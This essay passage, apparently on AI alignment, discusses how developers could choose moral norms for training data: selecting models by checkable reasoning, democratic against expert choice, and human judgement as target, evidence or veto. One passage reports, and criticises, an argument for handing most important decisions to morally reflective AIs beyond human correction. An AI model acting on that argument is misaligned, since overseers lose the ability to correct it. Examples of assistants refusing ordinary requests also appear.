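The second proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is for developers to train several very capable systems that reason in different ways, such as by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. Developers would test all of them on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then put moral questions to the ones that did best. This removes part of the circularity, because nobody's moral views decide which systems pass. But reasoning habits that work in physics may not work in ethics. A system could learn from physics to prefer the simplest theory that fits, and conclude that a norm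 with four exceptions must be wrong.

Bentham's Bulldog concedes the main difficulty, that reasoning may only make a system's beliefs more coherent. A system that starts with the wrong convictions would then remain wrong, and an ideal Kantian might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian. In the missing-partner example, better reasoning makes the three credences coherent but does not determine which row of the table to choose.

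### Who should choose

If nobody can prove which moral view is correct, it matters who decides. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare leaving the choice of a model's values to moral experts with leaving it to the people the model affects. Reasonable people disagree, so no expert can justify imposing a norm by demonstrating that it is true. Supporters of the democratic approach hope to justify norms politically instead, on the grounds that everyone affected had a say.

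One argument for democracy is that crowds judge well. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each of 101 voters independently has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time, but only about 16% of the time if each has a 45% chance. The theorem assumes that there is a right answer and that voters judge independently, which they don't if they have all asked the same chatbot. It could also support a vote among experts alone.

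Another argument is that experts who set a model's values coerce the people who use it. Steingrüber and Baum give the example of an assistant that refuses to order meat. They think this is coercion only if the user has no easy alternative, such as another assistant or a trip to the shop. A model that won't discuss the partner's phone doesn't coerce the woman if she can ask a different one. But if every developer trained on the same set of debates, she would get the same refusal from every model. So a shared moral dataset could create a legitimacy problem even if every norm in it were sound.

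Democratic choice is also circular, because someone has to choose the voting rules, and people could reasonably reject those as well. What everyone can agree on may also be too little to guide a model. Experts can still act under moral uncertainty, for example by weighting each moral theory by how likely it is to be right. Suppose an expert gives 60% to a theory on which looking at the phone scores −10 and 40% to one on which it scores +20, with leaving the phone alone scoring 0 on both. The expected score of looking is −6 + 8 = +2, so the expert would approve it although the theory against it is more likely to be right. This result depends on treating points in one theory as equal to points in another, and Dale and Saad note that it is hard to say how to compare them.

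Some evidence suggests that people will accept a fair procedure even when they dislike its result. For a project at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe surveyed about 1,000 online workers in the United States. Most said they would keep their view on abortion even if there were strong evidence about whether a fetus is conscious. Yet on average they agreed that democracy, long reflection or a debate between well-intentioned experts could produce a good policy. They still agreed, though less strongly, when told to assume that the procedure would reach the opposite of their own view, even on abortion.

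The scenario was generous, since it described a future in which everyone is brilliant, educated and well-meaning. Survey respondents also tend to agree with statements they are shown, and most expected the procedures to end up closer to their own view. The researchers asked about experts debating and didn't mention AI. The result is a reason to think people could see debate as legitimate, but only weak evidence that they would accept a debate between two chatbots.

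Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach is likely to be enough alone, and suggest ways to combine them. In one, the public names the reasons that matter in a case, and experts add missing reasons or veto some of those named. Debating models could do the experts' job of adding missing reasons without having any authority, since people would accept or strike out each suggestion.

### Target, evidence or veto

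Human judgement can have three different jobs in the method, and a developer has to choose between them before the results come in.

| Job of human judgement | What happens if people reject the debate's exception | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The developer trains the model to match people | The model copies their errors |
| Fallible evidence | The developer becomes less confident in the exception | Nobody knows how much less |
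| Veto | The developer keeps the exception out of the data | People also block good norms |

Human judgement is a convenient target because developers can measure it, and for etiquette it is close to the truth. But in the society of opened letters, a model trained to match human judgement would learn that husbands may open them. Dale and Saad point out that, instead of people's preferences, the target could be the output of a procedure, such as a referendum, or a moral standard, such as acting with compassion. If the target is a moral standard, people's verdicts are at most evidence of what it requires.

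Treating verdicts as fallible evidence fits both realism and wide reflective equilibrium. Suppose the debates leave a developer 70% confident in the exception, and most informed people then reject it. If such majorities are right 65% of the time, the odds fall from 2.33 to 2.33 × 0.35/0.65, or about 1.26, and the developer should be 56% confident. But nobody can estimate the 65% figure without a set of known correct answers. A developer could at least give more weight to people who have heard both sides, have nothing to gain and don't just repeat one another.

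A veto only requires people to recognise a norm they don't want a model to act on, which is easier than producing the right one. It guards against fluent arguments for something terrible, which matters when models can argue for almost anything. But a veto would also have blocked a wife's right to private letters in a society that rejected that right.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, objects to human control for a similar reason, arguing that people would probably ignore correct moral advice that they found strange. The post proposes eventually leaving most important decisions to AI systems that revise their values through reflection, once those systems are aligned, coherent and tested on smaller decisions. It answers the objection that this takes power away from people by pointing out that voters already hand decisions to representatives. But voters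 can remove their representatives, whereas the proposal would eventually give AI systems control of the legal system. If the AI systems' starting convictions were wrong, nobody could correct them.

For moral training data, the stakes are smaller and the jobs can be combined. While the developer is still working out a norm, people's verdicts can serve as evidence that may change it, and the arguments may change the verdicts. Before a model trained on the norm is deployed, a varied group of people can have a veto, but they must give their reasons and reconsider on a set date. If they block the exception for a missing partner because a violent husband could report his wife missing to get into her phone, the next debate can start from that objection.
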